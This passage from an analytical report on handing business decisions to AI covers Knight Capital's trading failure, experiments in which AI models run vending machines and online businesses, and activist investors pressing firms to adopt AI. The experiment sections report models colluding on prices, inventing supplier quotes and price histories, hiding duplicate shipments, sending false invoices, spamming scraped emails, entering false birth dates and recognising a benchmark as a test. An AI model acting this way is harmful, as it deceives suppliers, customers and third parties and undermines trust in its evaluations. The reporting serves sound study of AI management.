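The chief executive's certification did not protect Knight. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply with the market access rule, but the rule required a statement that its controls did comply. Neither the chief executive nor eight senior employees who had signed a report with a similar mistake noticed the difference, and the SEC accepted that the error was unintentional. More seriously, the reviews behind the certificate had never considered what would happen if the order-sending software malfunctioned, so correcting the wording would not have revealed the danger.

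The losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Within days, a group of investors rescued it with $400 million in return for securities they could convert into most of its shares. One of the investors, the high-frequency trading firm Getco, merged with Knight in July 2013. That October, Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

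The fine was less than 3% of the trading loss, so Knight's owners lost much more from the error and the rescue than from the penalty. After the failure, Knight merged with a firm that relied even more heavily on algorithms, rather than returning to human traders.

### Limits that traders cannot override

European regulators reviewed brokers' controls after a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. ESMA drew on that review for its 2026 briefing, which is non-binding guidance. The briefing distinguishes soft blocks, which warn traders but let them go ahead, from hard blocks, which traders cannot override. Under this guidance, firms should change a hard block only through a review involving their risk and compliance staff. They must also apply the limits to both a customer's whole order and each piece of it, so that a program cannot get round the limits by splitting the order.

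A firm that uses a supplier's algorithm remains responsible for it and must be able to switch it off without the supplier's consent. Traders call this control a kill switch. Knight Capital had an automatic shutdown for some of its trading strategies, but not for the software that failed.

ESMA treats trading as algorithmic if a program chooses the price, timing or quantity of an order, even if a trader has to authorise it. Some firms argue that this authorisation means they don't practise algorithmic trading. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the trader has formal authority over the order and the program has real authority. ESMA regulates according to real authority, so a firm cannot avoid the controls by having a trader authorise each order.

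The controls are cheap enough that firms have little reason to go back to manual trading. The SEC's estimates, reported in PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*, work out at about $92,000 a year for each of the roughly 500 brokers that the market access rule covers, including staff time, hardware and software.

### What drove firms to automate

Pressure from clients and rivals explains most of the change. A pension fund could compare the price it paid for its IBM shares with that day's average, so a brokerage that kept using expensive floor brokers risked losing the fund's business. Firms that traded for themselves had to be faster than their rivals or miss the profit altogether. Regulators added to the pressure by opening the market to electronic exchanges and protecting only price quotes that could be filled automatically.

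Trading firms could automate without shareholder pressure. Getco became one of the leading high-frequency traders before it merged with Knight, when it had no publicly traded shares and so no activist could have threatened its managers with a proxy contest. Investors may have pressed listed brokerages to automate, but a brokerage that refused would have lost clients even without that pressure.

Firms also did not need a legal duty to their shareholders to make them adopt trading algorithms. A shareholder who sued a brokerage's directors for keeping human traders would have had to overcome the business judgment rule, which protected the Chicago Cubs' directors when they refused to install stadium lights. Brokers do owe a legal duty to their customers, rather than their shareholders, to seek the best available terms for customers' trades. That duty could favour algorithms where they get better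 prices.

After Knight's failure, a shareholder could argue that the board had neglected its oversight duty, since the firm had broken a rule designed to prevent such failures. But the SEC's findings describe missing checks and incomplete reviews, which look more like carelessness than bad faith.

### How far the comparison with other decisions holds

Trading firms gave up approving each order because the delay would have cost them the whole profit. The retailer's weekly pricing is its closest equivalent to trading, but its pricing manager can approve a list in an afternoon, and that delay costs little unless rivals change their prices every few minutes. Mergers are much less like trades, since they take months to negotiate and the board would rarely lose a deal by studying it for two weeks.

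It is also much harder to tell whether AI is good at the larger decisions. A trading firm can compare thousands of trades a day with the market price a few minutes later. Suppose a company's managers choose successful acquisitions half the time, and an AI system would do so 60% of the time. The company would need the results of about 100 acquisitions to be reasonably sure the difference was not luck, which would take fifty years at two a year. Hiring has a further problem, because a company never sees how well the applicants it rejected would have done.

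Trades are also easier to undo. A firm that buys the wrong shares can usually sell them within minutes at a small loss. Knight lost so much because its mistaken trades had reached $6.65 billion before anyone stopped them, and even then the loss was about 7% of that sum. A retailer that buys the wrong competitor may lose most of what it paid, and it cannot rehire the managers who left after the merger as easily as a trader can buy back shares.

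Brokers can also write many of their safety rules as numbers, such as a maximum price or a maximum loss. The retailer's board could cap what an AI system spends, but that would not stop it from buying an unsuitable company at a fair price. Even in trading, people often kept the larger decision. Hendershott and colleagues mainly measured how algorithms carried out orders, and a pension fund could use such an algorithm while its managers still chose which shares to own. The closest equivalent at the retailer would be an AI system that sets prices within a strategy the board has chosen.

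The comparison could become closer if companies reorganise their decisions to suit AI. Hendershott and colleagues found that algorithmic trading made the average trade in large stocks smaller, as programs split up orders that a broker might once have filled in a single deal. The retailer could do something similar by renting fifty temporary shops instead of signing ten long leases, and letting an AI system open and close them according to their sales. Each decision would be small and cheap to reverse, and its results quick to measure, so there would be less need for a person to approve it. The board would still need to limit total spending, because a system allowed to spend up to $5 million on a project could carry out a $50 million expansion without approval by dividing it into eleven projects.

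## Experiments that put AI in charge of a business

An AI chief executive is much harder to assess than a trading algorithm, whose purchases a firm can check within minutes. Researchers have therefore given AI systems small businesses to run, some simulated and some real, and measured how much money they had at the end. Boards will come under pressure to hand over control only if AI manages better than people do. By December 2026, the best models made steady profits from a simulated vending machine but lost money when they had to start real businesses.

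### Real businesses with real customers

The newest test is *Make Me a Million-Bench*, run by Andon Labs, a company that studies AI safety by letting AI systems run businesses. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses, with $1,000 per business. Over 77 hours starting on 30 November 2026, the models came up with the ideas, built the websites, bought advertising and served customers. They were not allowed to send unsolicited messages, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to sell something that customers could not get by asking a chatbot.

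In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), all fifteen businesses lost money. Together they took $826 from 12 sales and lost $2,742. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but had the smallest average loss, $89 per business, because it spent little on advertising. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203 per business. One of its businesses, which printed funeral programmes on the same day, had the highest revenue of the fifteen, $338, and the largest loss, $503. Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost an average of $256 per business.

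Leaving the $1,000 in the bank would have beaten every model, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is the best manager. No human founders took part, and few would have made a profit in their first 77 hours. The closest comparison with humans is in advertising, where Claude turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, against about 4% for a typical business run by people.

The losses also leave out the cost of running the models, which can exceed everything else a small business spends. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar test in which seven models each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had earned no revenue, spent about $360 on purchases and cost about $2,800 to run.

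Some of the models also did harm. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Andon Labs' ban on unsolicited messages may be one reason its test went more smoothly.

An AI-run shop that Andon Labs set up in San Francisco has also done badly. It has no customers and is losing money fast, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which summarises a local news report from September.

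### Freelance projects and office work

AI does much better when someone else has decided what needs doing. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often human reviewers judge the result at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, while GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on about 21%.

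A sixteenfold improvement in thirteen months is a good reason not to treat AI's present failures in business as permanent. But a freelance client chooses the project, writes the instructions, supplies the files and can inspect the work on delivery, whereas executives have to choose the project themselves. An AI that can draw a good floor plan for a new shop has not shown that it can judge whether the retailer should open one. A bad decision to open a shop is also harder to undo than a bad floor plan, because the retailer may be tied to the shop for the length of its lease.

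Ordinary office work is a little closer to management, because the instructions are less complete. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### The simulated vending machine

Simulations let researchers repeat a year of business many times. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices, restocks the machine and pays $2 a day for the site. Some suppliers go out of business or try to cheat the model, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money in the bank after a simulated year, averaged over several runs.

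GPT-6 Astra has averaged $15,515 on Vending-Bench. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) ranked GPT-6 Sol second in September, with $14,428. Newer models do not always earn more than older ones. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, while its predecessor, Opus 5, made $11,182.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times the best model's result. That figure is a calculation, and actual people running the vending machine might earn far less. The best scores have risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, AI would need almost five more years to reach $63,000, but the Remote Labor Index shows that a slow trend can change quickly.

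*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), the first version of the test, found in early 2025 that the best models of the time made a profit in most runs, but that every model failed badly in some. A model might misread a delivery schedule, forget an order, or get stuck in a "meltdown" loop from which it rarely recovered. These failures did not coincide with the model running out of memory. Averaging the results can hide such failures, which matter to shareholders because their company gets only one run. The leading models now work at a steady rate through the whole simulated year.

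Models have also begun to recognise the test. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th in the simulation in November 2026. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report, explains that the model recalled details from the paper describing the benchmark. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. The same model outsold its rivals in the test with real customers that began on 30 November, so its rank in the simulation was a poor guide to its real sales.

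### Project Vend and the AI chief executive

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost about $15 online, Claudius did not take the offer. Anthropic lists this among the opportunities that a human manager would have taken.

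For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools and opened shops in New York and London. It also added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to set targets and pressure Claudius to perform. The Decoder reports that the business became profitable and mostly stopped having loss-making weeks. But *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (IntuitionLabs, 2026) points out that the model, instructions, tools and roles all changed at once, so nobody knows which changes helped.

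Cash, the chief executive, probably deserves little of the credit. Anthropic found that discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, but Cash also tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Both agents were versions of Claude, which may be why Cash was so bad at correcting the other. The retailer would face the same difficulty if it replaced its pricing manager with a second AI from the same supplier.

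The agents were also confused about who held authority. When staff voted on a name for the AI chief executive, Claudius thought they were electing someone to the post and nearly gave the job to an employee. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* exploited this confusion when Anthropic let them test the system in their newsroom. They forged a document in which the company's board suspended Cash's powers and ended all sales for profit. Cash argued for a while, then accepted the document, and the machine gave away its goods. A human chief executive would have called a director to check. Directors act through resolutions and minutes, so an AI that cannot tell a real resolution from a forged one is not ready to run a company, even if it sets prices well.

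Andon Labs' co-founder, Lukas Petersson, has said the vending machine in Anthropic's office kept improving. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026), he said that a year after it started, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Petersson has a commercial interest in AI-run businesses and did not cite a trial with human managers. But the claim is plausible for a vending machine, where most decisions are small, frequent and easy to check, like the retailer's weekly prices.

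### What models do when told to maximise profit

Shareholders would want to know how an AI manager makes money as well as how much. In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of the simulation, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began to coordinate their prices once they learned they were competing. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

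Opus 5 broke 11 such truces, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also invented competing quotes to push suppliers' prices down. It recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements.

The three models that Andon Labs tested in September did not collude, but all of them deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of concealing duplicate shipments.

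At a real company, this conduct would expose both the business and its directors to liability, because directors have a duty of oversight. If Petrin is right that known failures of similar systems put directors on notice, the published vending results would do so for any board that plans to let such a model negotiate with suppliers.

Honesty may also cost money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 colluded less than earlier models and did not deceive anyone, but also earned less. This is weak support for Hendrycks's argument that competition favours AI with fewer ethical constraints, because Opus 4.8 also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, an unrelated test of spatial reasoning, and may have been less capable at these tasks. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5, the successor to Opus 4.8 on the leaderboard, went back towards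 the earlier models' behaviour and made excuses for it.

### AI advisers under shareholder pressure

The vending models were told that only the bank balance counted. Park gave four models twenty business scenarios, at first with neutral instructions. In one scenario, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising. The company can keep producing and monitor the levels, or stop and find the source.

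Park then added one of three kinds of pressure: fiduciary duty and shareholder returns, a financial crisis, or competition from rivals. Each model answered every version 50 times. Park counted a reversal when a model that had mostly chosen the scrupulous option, such as stopping production, mostly chose the other option under pressure.

| Model | Scenarios in which it favoured the scrupulous option without pressure | Cases in which pressure reversed the choice |
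|---|---|---|
| Llama before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

GPT and Claude never reversed under pressure in cases about physical safety or honesty. In cases about harm to third parties, GPT reversed 78% of the time and Claude 11%. The reversal rates combine all three kinds of pressure, so they do not show the effect of an appeal to fiduciary duty alone. Park also used small, cheap versions of GPT and Claude, and larger models may behave differently.

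A company can estimate in advance how firmly a model will hold to a recommendation. Suppose the model chooses the scrupulous option with probability p when nobody presses it. To bring that down to an even chance, pressure must move the model's behaviour by a distance of at least:

−½ × ln(4 × p × (1 − p))

The distance is zero if p is 50%, 0.51 if p is 90%, and 1.61 if p is 99%. The last few percentage points therefore make a model much harder to sway. Pressure reversed the trained version of Llama's choice in two of the four scenarios with a distance below 0.3, and in none of the nine with a distance above 1.

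Before alignment training, Llama ranked shareholders above employees, customers, communities and sustainability in 69% of answers. After training, that figure fell to 28%, while the proportion of answers that put customers first rose from 8% to 42%. An investor who wants the retailer run strictly for shareholders might therefore find an AI manager less likely to do so than a chief executive whose pay depends on the share price.

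A model that resists shareholder pressure may still serve shareholders well. Blue Bell's investors would have been better off if the company had stopped production before its ice cream killed anyone. The law lets directors consider shareholders' long-term interests, so they would rarely breach their duties by following a model's scrupulous recommendation.

In the earlier *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), named after the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, Biancotti and colleagues asked models to act as the chief executive of a financial firm that could repay its debts by misusing customers' money, which would be plainly illegal. The models varied widely in their willingness to do so. When the researchers changed the expected profit, the firm's attitude to risk or the strength of regulation, the models' answers shifted as economic theory predicts, though by different amounts.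 This suggests that a model's good conduct, like an executive's, depends partly on its instructions and the penalties it expects.

That may explain why Claude models refused almost every questionable option in Park's scenarios but still cheated suppliers in the vending simulation. Park asked a single question in which the ethical choice was easy to see. The vending models made thousands of small decisions towards a target measured only in money, and could slip into misconduct one email at a time. The models also differed in size and age. Running a company looks more like the vending task, so a board should not rely on a model's answers to an ethics questionnaire.

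### What simulations leave out

Vending-Bench ends on a known date and scores only cash. A model that cheats a supplier in the final month loses nothing, whereas a real company needs suppliers the following year. A year is long enough to test a pricing policy, but the retailer may need longer to build one warehouse, and longer still to learn whether the location was right.

Short tests also tend to miss rare disasters. If a crisis comes once in twenty years on average, five simulated years have a 77% chance of containing none. An AI that earns more than human managers in normal years but bankrupts the company in a crisis would look like the better manager in most such tests.

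In a 2024 simulation, Mudassir and colleagues at the University of Cambridge had students, bank executives and OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, each run a car company. GPT-4o beat most of the human players on market measures, but the virtual board dismissed it sooner because it coped badly with sudden shocks, such as the fall in demand during the pandemic. For the same reason, a real board might reasonably keep a human chief executive who made lower profits.

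Nobody in a simulation can sue or go to prison. Even in the tests with real money, the people who ran them were responsible for what the models did. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered false birth dates on sign-up forms, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to. The retailer would be responsible for thousands of such choices, and any saving in managers' pay would have to cover the resulting claims.

Rivals also adapt, which lowers the return on good management. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 when it ran the vending business without competitors, but 27% less, $10,530, against two other models. Grok 4.7's average fell by 25% and Opus 5.5's by 12%. The $50 million the retailer hopes to gain from AI pricing might shrink in the same way once its competitors bought similar systems, and much of the difference would go to customers through lower prices.

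These experiments measure AI working alone, sometimes against people working alone. They also don't compare it with a manager who uses the same AI and can overrule it, which is the comparison that matters most to a board. The retailer could run that trial itself by letting AI set prices unaided in 100 shops and requiring a manager's approval in 100 similar ones. Within a few months it would know whether the approval was worth its cost. It could not test who should divide the capital budget this way, because it makes that decision only once a year.

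## Investor campaigns and buyouts built on AI, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026, activist investors began publicly accusing companies of adopting AI too slowly. They asked for better tools, smaller staffs and new directors. None of the campaigns described here asked a company to let AI make its executive decisions. The best documented campaign was at Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat.

### Irenic's plan for Snap

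On 31 March 2026 the hedge fund Irenic Capital Management wrote an open letter to Evan Spiegel, Snap's co-founder and chief executive. Irenic had an economic interest in about 2.5% of Snap's Class A shares, partly through derivatives. In the letter, *Irenic Sends Letter to Snap Inc. Co-Founder and CEO Evan Spiegel* (2026), Irenic complained that a dollar invested when Snap went public was now worth 23 cents, and set out a plan to raise the share price from $3.93 to $26.37.

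Irenic's letter to Snap has seven headings, though journalists called it a six-point plan and Irenic published its recommendations online as "6 Steps to 7X". Three of the headings involve AI. Irenic wanted Snap to use AI to target advertisements better, as Facebook had done, and to earn more from its chatbot and its huge collection of images and video. According to TheWrap's *Snap Inc. Shares Jump Over 13% as Activist Investor Irenic Capital Management*, earning more from these included replacing Snap's AI partners Microsoft and Perplexity with Google's Gemini, OpenAI and Anthropic.

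Irenic also recommended that Snap cut its staff by 21%, stating that "AI can and should replace many existing roles", as quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *An investor told Snap it should replace workers with AI* (2026). Snap's staff had grown from about 3,000 before the pandemic to more than 5,200, and Irenic's letter cited the payments company Block, which had announced a 40% cut while adopting AI.

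The other four headings had little to do with AI. Under them, the letter called for Snap to close or spin off Specs, its augmented-reality glasses, which had cost more than $3.5 billion and were using about $500 million a year. It also called for Snap to tie two-thirds of employees' share awards to performance, buy back $5.8 billion of its own shares, and give Class A shareholders one vote per share. The letter doesn't estimate how much of the rise to $26.37 would come from AI and how much from other changes, including the buyback.

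### Shareholders without votes

The last request shows how weak Irenic's position was. Irenic told Spiegel that it could "only attempt to persuade" him. Spiegel and his co-founder, Bobby Murphy, control over 99% of the votes, according to Snap's *2025 Annual Report*, and Class A shares carry no votes except where Delaware law requires them. Irenic could have bought every Class A share, about 85% of the total, and still not have been able to elect a director.

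A proxy contest was therefore impossible, and no bidder could take over Snap without the founders' consent. A lawsuit over slow adoption of AI would have had to overcome the business judgment rule. Even Irenic's voting proposal would have left the founders in control, since Irenic estimated that public shareholders would have held only 36% of the votes.

Snap pays employees largely in shares, and it warns investors that it may struggle to attract and keep staff if the share price falls. A founder whom nobody can outvote may therefore still respond to critics who persuade the market that the company is badly run.

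Irenic could also profit even if Snap made none of the changes it sought. Bloomberg's *Snap Attracts Activist Investor Irenic in Call for Changes* (2026) reported that Snap's shares closed up 14.4% at $4.60 on the day of the letter. Irenic's stake, equivalent to about 36 million shares, gained about $21 million on paper that day, roughly twice Gantchev's estimate of the average cost of a proxy fight.

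In *Shareholder Activism*, the lawyers Mantel and Reda (2026) describe SpaceX's plans to go public with shares that let Elon Musk decide any shareholder vote. They expect other companies to use SpaceX's rules as a reference point, so founder control of this kind may become more common.

### What caused the job cuts

On 15 April, fifteen days after the letter, Snap announced that about 1,000 people would leave and that it would close more than 300 vacancies. Spiegel (2026) did not mention Irenic in his message to staff, *Organizational Changes at Snap*. He told them that AI let small teams do more and reduced repetitive work, and that he expected the changes to save more than $500 million a year.

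Snap's cut of 1,000 jobs was smaller than the one Irenic recommended, though The Next Web's *Snap cuts 1,000 jobs as Spiegel bets AI can do the work* (2026) said the numbers matched almost exactly. Snap had 5,261 full-time employees at the end of 2025 (Fortune, 2026), so Irenic's 21% would have been about 1,100 of them. Spiegel wrote that the 1,000 people included 16% of full-time staff, or about 840, which suggests that the rest were not full-time employees.

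Snap had also been moving in this direction before Irenic's letter. In September 2025, Spiegel (2025) told employees in *14 Years at Snap Inc* that the company faced a "crucible moment" and would try using squads of 10 to 15 people for its big new projects. AI was then writing about a quarter of Snap's code and handling 67% of customer support inquiries, up from 3%. By April 2026 it was writing more than 65% of new code, according to Reuters' *Snap to Cut 1,000 Jobs on AI Efficiency and Activist Pressure* (2026). In its letter, Irenic quoted the "crucible moment" passage with approval and complained only that Snap was acting too slowly.

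Snap also had strong financial reasons to cut costs. It had never made a full-year net profit, and its advertising revenue had grown only 5% in the last quarter of 2025. It had already laid off 20% of its staff in 2022 and another 10% in 2024, without any campaign by Irenic.

Spiegel's memo describes "several months" of review before the announcement. If that is accurate, Irenic's public letter could not have started the process, though private pressure might have come earlier. The letter might still have made the cuts larger or brought them forward, but only Snap's internal records from before and after 31 March could settle that. Snap did something Irenic had asked for, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did so because Irenic asked.

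Snap kept its Specs glasses despite Irenic's demands. Spiegel (2026), in *15 Years at Snap Inc*, called the glasses an "asymmetric bet" worth making. Hutchinson (2026), in *Snap confirms initial shipments of Specs glasses*, reported that the first pairs reached customers in December, to mixed reviews. Another investor, Blue Duck Capital (2026), had by then asked Snap to raise outside money for Specs, a milder request than closing it. As one would expect of an investor with no votes, Irenic appears to have got its way on costs, where Spiegel already agreed with it, but not on Specs, where he disagreed.

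It is also unclear how much of the work AI took over. Sam Altman of OpenAI has used "AI washing" to describe companies blaming AI for job cuts they would have made anyway. Snap's growing use of AI for code and customer support makes its explanation plausible, but if Snap had over-hired, as Irenic alleged, it could have cut staff without AI. Investors welcomed the news, and the shares rose 8% to 9% before the market opened.

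### Tripadvisor, Match and others

Starboard Value had more leverage at the travel website Tripadvisor, where it held a 9% stake. In February 2026 it called the company "massively late and incredibly slow" to build an AI version of its service, and warned that it might try to overhaul the board. Starboard had also called for the company to explore a sale. Roughneen (2026) reports in *AI lights up new avenues for activists while reviving classic themes* that Tripadvisor agreed in March to add four directors.

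Anson Funds won a former television executive a seat on the board of the dating company Match in March 2025, after a campaign in which AI was one theme. Anson has also worked with the film studio Lionsgate on a plan to use AI to make staff more productive and find new revenue. At Snap, a second investor, Randian Capital, asked for more use of AI the day after Irenic's letter. By early May, Randian wanted the whole company put up for sale.

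| Company and investor | What the investor wanted | Outcome | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snap, Irenic | AI in advertising, fewer staff, an end to Specs | About 1,000 people left; Snap kept Specs | AI tools, staff cuts |
| Snap, Randian | AI for efficiency, then a sale | Still independent in September 2026 | AI tools, new owner |
| Tripadvisor, Starboard | Faster AI development, a possible sale | Four new directors | AI tools, new directors |
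| Match, Anson | A shake-up that included AI | One new director | AI tools, new director |
| Lionsgate, Anson | AI for productivity and new revenue | The investor is helping with the plan | AI tools |

Some campaigns that journalists group with these are about what a company sells rather than how it makes decisions, so a board could agree to them without using any AI itself. Starboard urged Riot Platforms, a bitcoin miner, to supply its 1.7 gigawatts of power in Texas to the AI industry. Palliser Capital told two Japanese companies, the toilet maker Toto and the seasoning maker Ajinomoto, to make more of the parts they produce for computer chips.

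None of the investors in the table asked for executive decisions to pass to AI. Irenic wanted Spiegel to stay and have a "second act" like Steve Jobs's at Apple, while Starboard and Anson wanted different people on the board. *Activist Investors Are Holding Boards Accountable for AI Strategy*, by Morgan Stanley bankers Miles, Rosewater and Williams, lists what activists usually request, such as higher profit margins from AI and a clearer explanation of the company's AI strategy. It adds that activists sometimes seek new directors to strengthen oversight of the shift to AI, which would mean more human supervision.

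Snapchat has 493 million daily users, so employees could not approve every advertisement each user sees. An investor who asks for better AI targeting is asking the company to let software make billions of small decisions within limits that people set. Like the retailer's weekly prices, these decisions can be delegated without changing who controls the capital budget.

### How much activism there is

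Barclays counted 62 new activist campaigns worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, down 11% from a year earlier. Activists won 45 board seats during the quarter, and nine chief executives resigned within a year of a campaign. Some of the nine may have left for other reasons, since companies that attract activists are often already doing badly.

According to Barclays figures cited by Mantel and Reda, the share of campaigns demanding a sale, merger or other deal fell from a record 61% in the last quarter of 2025 to 29% in the first quarter of 2026, below the four-year average of 43%. Activists turned instead to operations, spending and governance, where complaints about AI fit more easily.

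These figures cover activism of every kind, and most of the campaigns may not have mentioned AI, so the 45 board seats can't all be counted as wins for AI. Barclays forecast that AI adoption would become a major theme in new campaigns, with investors pressing companies to cut costs faster and to leave businesses that AI would make unprofitable.

### Whether slow adoption is enough to lose a seat

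Miles and colleagues argue that companies are more exposed to activists if they cannot explain how AI fits their strategy or what their spending on it will achieve. But Zaba and Liekefett, who run the law firm Sidley's practice defending companies against activists, think criticism of a company's AI is unlikely to succeed without evidence of a wider governance failure (*The Flaw in the Emerging AI Activist Playbook*, 2026).

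Morgan Stanley and Sidley both earn fees from boards worried about AI, so neither has much reason to tell them to ignore the subject. Morgan Stanley can advise a company on how to present its AI strategy, and Sidley can advise it on how to show that directors are supervising AI properly.

The campaigns so far fit Sidley's view better. Before Starboard escalated its campaign over AI, Tripadvisor's chair had faced 70% opposition at the 2025 annual meeting, and two other directors had faced more than 45%. Snap had lost most of its shareholders' money over nine years. In each case, an investor added AI to the arguments against a company that was already unpopular. The evidence that investors force boards to adopt AI would be much stronger if a profitable company with a respected board had lost seats only because it preferred human decision-makers, but none of these companies was in that position.

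The two views may converge if AI becomes more profitable. Once most travel websites earn more by using AI well, falling behind will itself look like poor governance, and Starboard would need to rely less on other grievances to support its complaint. Activists could also start attacking companies for spending too much on AI. Miles, who co-heads Morgan Stanley's mergers business, says they have not yet done so broadly, but expects them to where companies cannot show returns.

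### Buying companies in order to automate them

An investor who buys the whole company doesn't have to persuade its board. Some funds now buy accounting firms, call centres and other service businesses to automate their work. The venture capital firm General Catalyst set aside $1.5 billion for this approach, TechCrunch reported in September 2025. General Catalyst creates an AI company for a particular industry, and that company then buys established firms in the industry along with their customers.

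One of these companies, Titan, makes AI tools for firms that manage other businesses' computer systems, and bought one such firm, RFA. Marc Bhargava of General Catalyst, an investor in Titan, told TechCrunch that Titan had automated 38% of typical tasks in trials and that the aim was to at least double the profit margins of the firms it buys. A rival, Thrive Holdings, buys accounting and IT firms. In December 2025, OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings and agreed to put its own specialists to work there.

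Service firms suit this strategy because their wage bills are large compared with their profits. An invented firm with revenue of $10 million might spend $7 million on staff and $2 million on other costs, making a profit of $1 million. If AI saves a seventh of the wage bill, net of the AI's cost, profit doubles. A fund that bought the firm for eight times its original profit would have paid $8 million, and at the same multiple the firm would now be worth $16 million. That is a gain of 100%, compared with the 33% that the buyer of a listed company needed in the earlier example. The gain would shrink if customers learned of the savings and demanded lower fees.

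These purchases also avoid the problem Grossman and Hart identified, in which small shareholders refuse to sell because they want the whole gain. A private firm usually has only a few owners, who can agree on a price and sell. Nobody has forced these owners to hand anything to AI. Their competitors may have less choice, because a firm that still does all its work by hand could lose clients to one that has automated a third of its work and lowered its fees.

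Among listed companies, the nearest example is the video game publisher Electronic Arts. In September 2025 it agreed to a $55 billion buyout by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and the investment firms Silver Lake and Affinity Partners, who planned to borrow $20 billion of the price. People involved told the Financial Times that the buyers were betting that AI would cut costs and raise profits significantly. This resembles Manne's account, in which buyers look for companies they can run more profitably, except that the board welcomed the offer. The buyers offered about 25% more than the earlier share price, so they must expect large gains, but they were also attracted by games that sell every year and the room to borrow against them.

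In all these deals, people still decide what to buy, whom to dismiss and which tasks to automate. The new owners gain control of the company, and AI takes over some of the employees' work.

### Shareholders who want more oversight

Other shareholders have pressed companies to be more careful with AI. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, asked Apple to report on how it used AI and disclose any ethical guidelines it followed. The proposal won 37.5% of the vote in February 2024, and a similar one at Netflix that June won 43.3%. At Microsoft's meeting in December 2024, about 36% supported a conservative group's request for a report on the risks in how the company obtains AI training data.

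All three proposals failed, and shareholder proposals of this kind are not binding even when they pass. Support near 40% is still hard for a board to ignore, because it has to include large institutions as well as campaigners. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, for example, backed the Apple proposal. But the requests were modest, since a company could publish the reports and keep automating as fast as before. An investor could therefore consistently support both the AFL-CIO and Irenic.

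Sponsors have since found it harder to get shareholder proposals to a vote. In November 2025 the SEC's staff said that for the coming season they would stop ruling on most companies' requests to leave a proposal out. A company that says it has a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal can now do so with little risk of SEC objection, and a sponsor who disagrees may have to go to court.

Proxy advisers, which advise institutional investors on how to vote, can put directors' seats at risk more directly. Glass Lewis, one of the two largest, added a policy on AI to its American guidelines for 2025. Glass Lewis expects boards of companies that use or develop AI to oversee the risks. If poor oversight of AI has caused shareholders material harm, it may recommend voting against the directors responsible. Otherwise, it will generally not oppose directors over AI. Under this policy, a board could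 lose votes for letting a faulty pricing system run unchecked, but not for keeping human price-setters.

Proxy advisers are losing influence. Glass Lewis has said it will stop issuing a single standard set of recommendations by 2027. In January 2026 JPMorgan introduced its own system to replace proxy advisers entirely. Mantel and Reda report that the system uses AI to gather and analyse data from annual meetings to help the bank decide how to vote. JPMorgan's staff still make the decisions. But an investor that votes at thousands of meetings a year has little time for each, and if its staff came to approve whatever the system suggested, AI would have real authority over who sits on boards before it had any authority within them.

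## Companies that have brought AI into the boardroom, and surveys of directors

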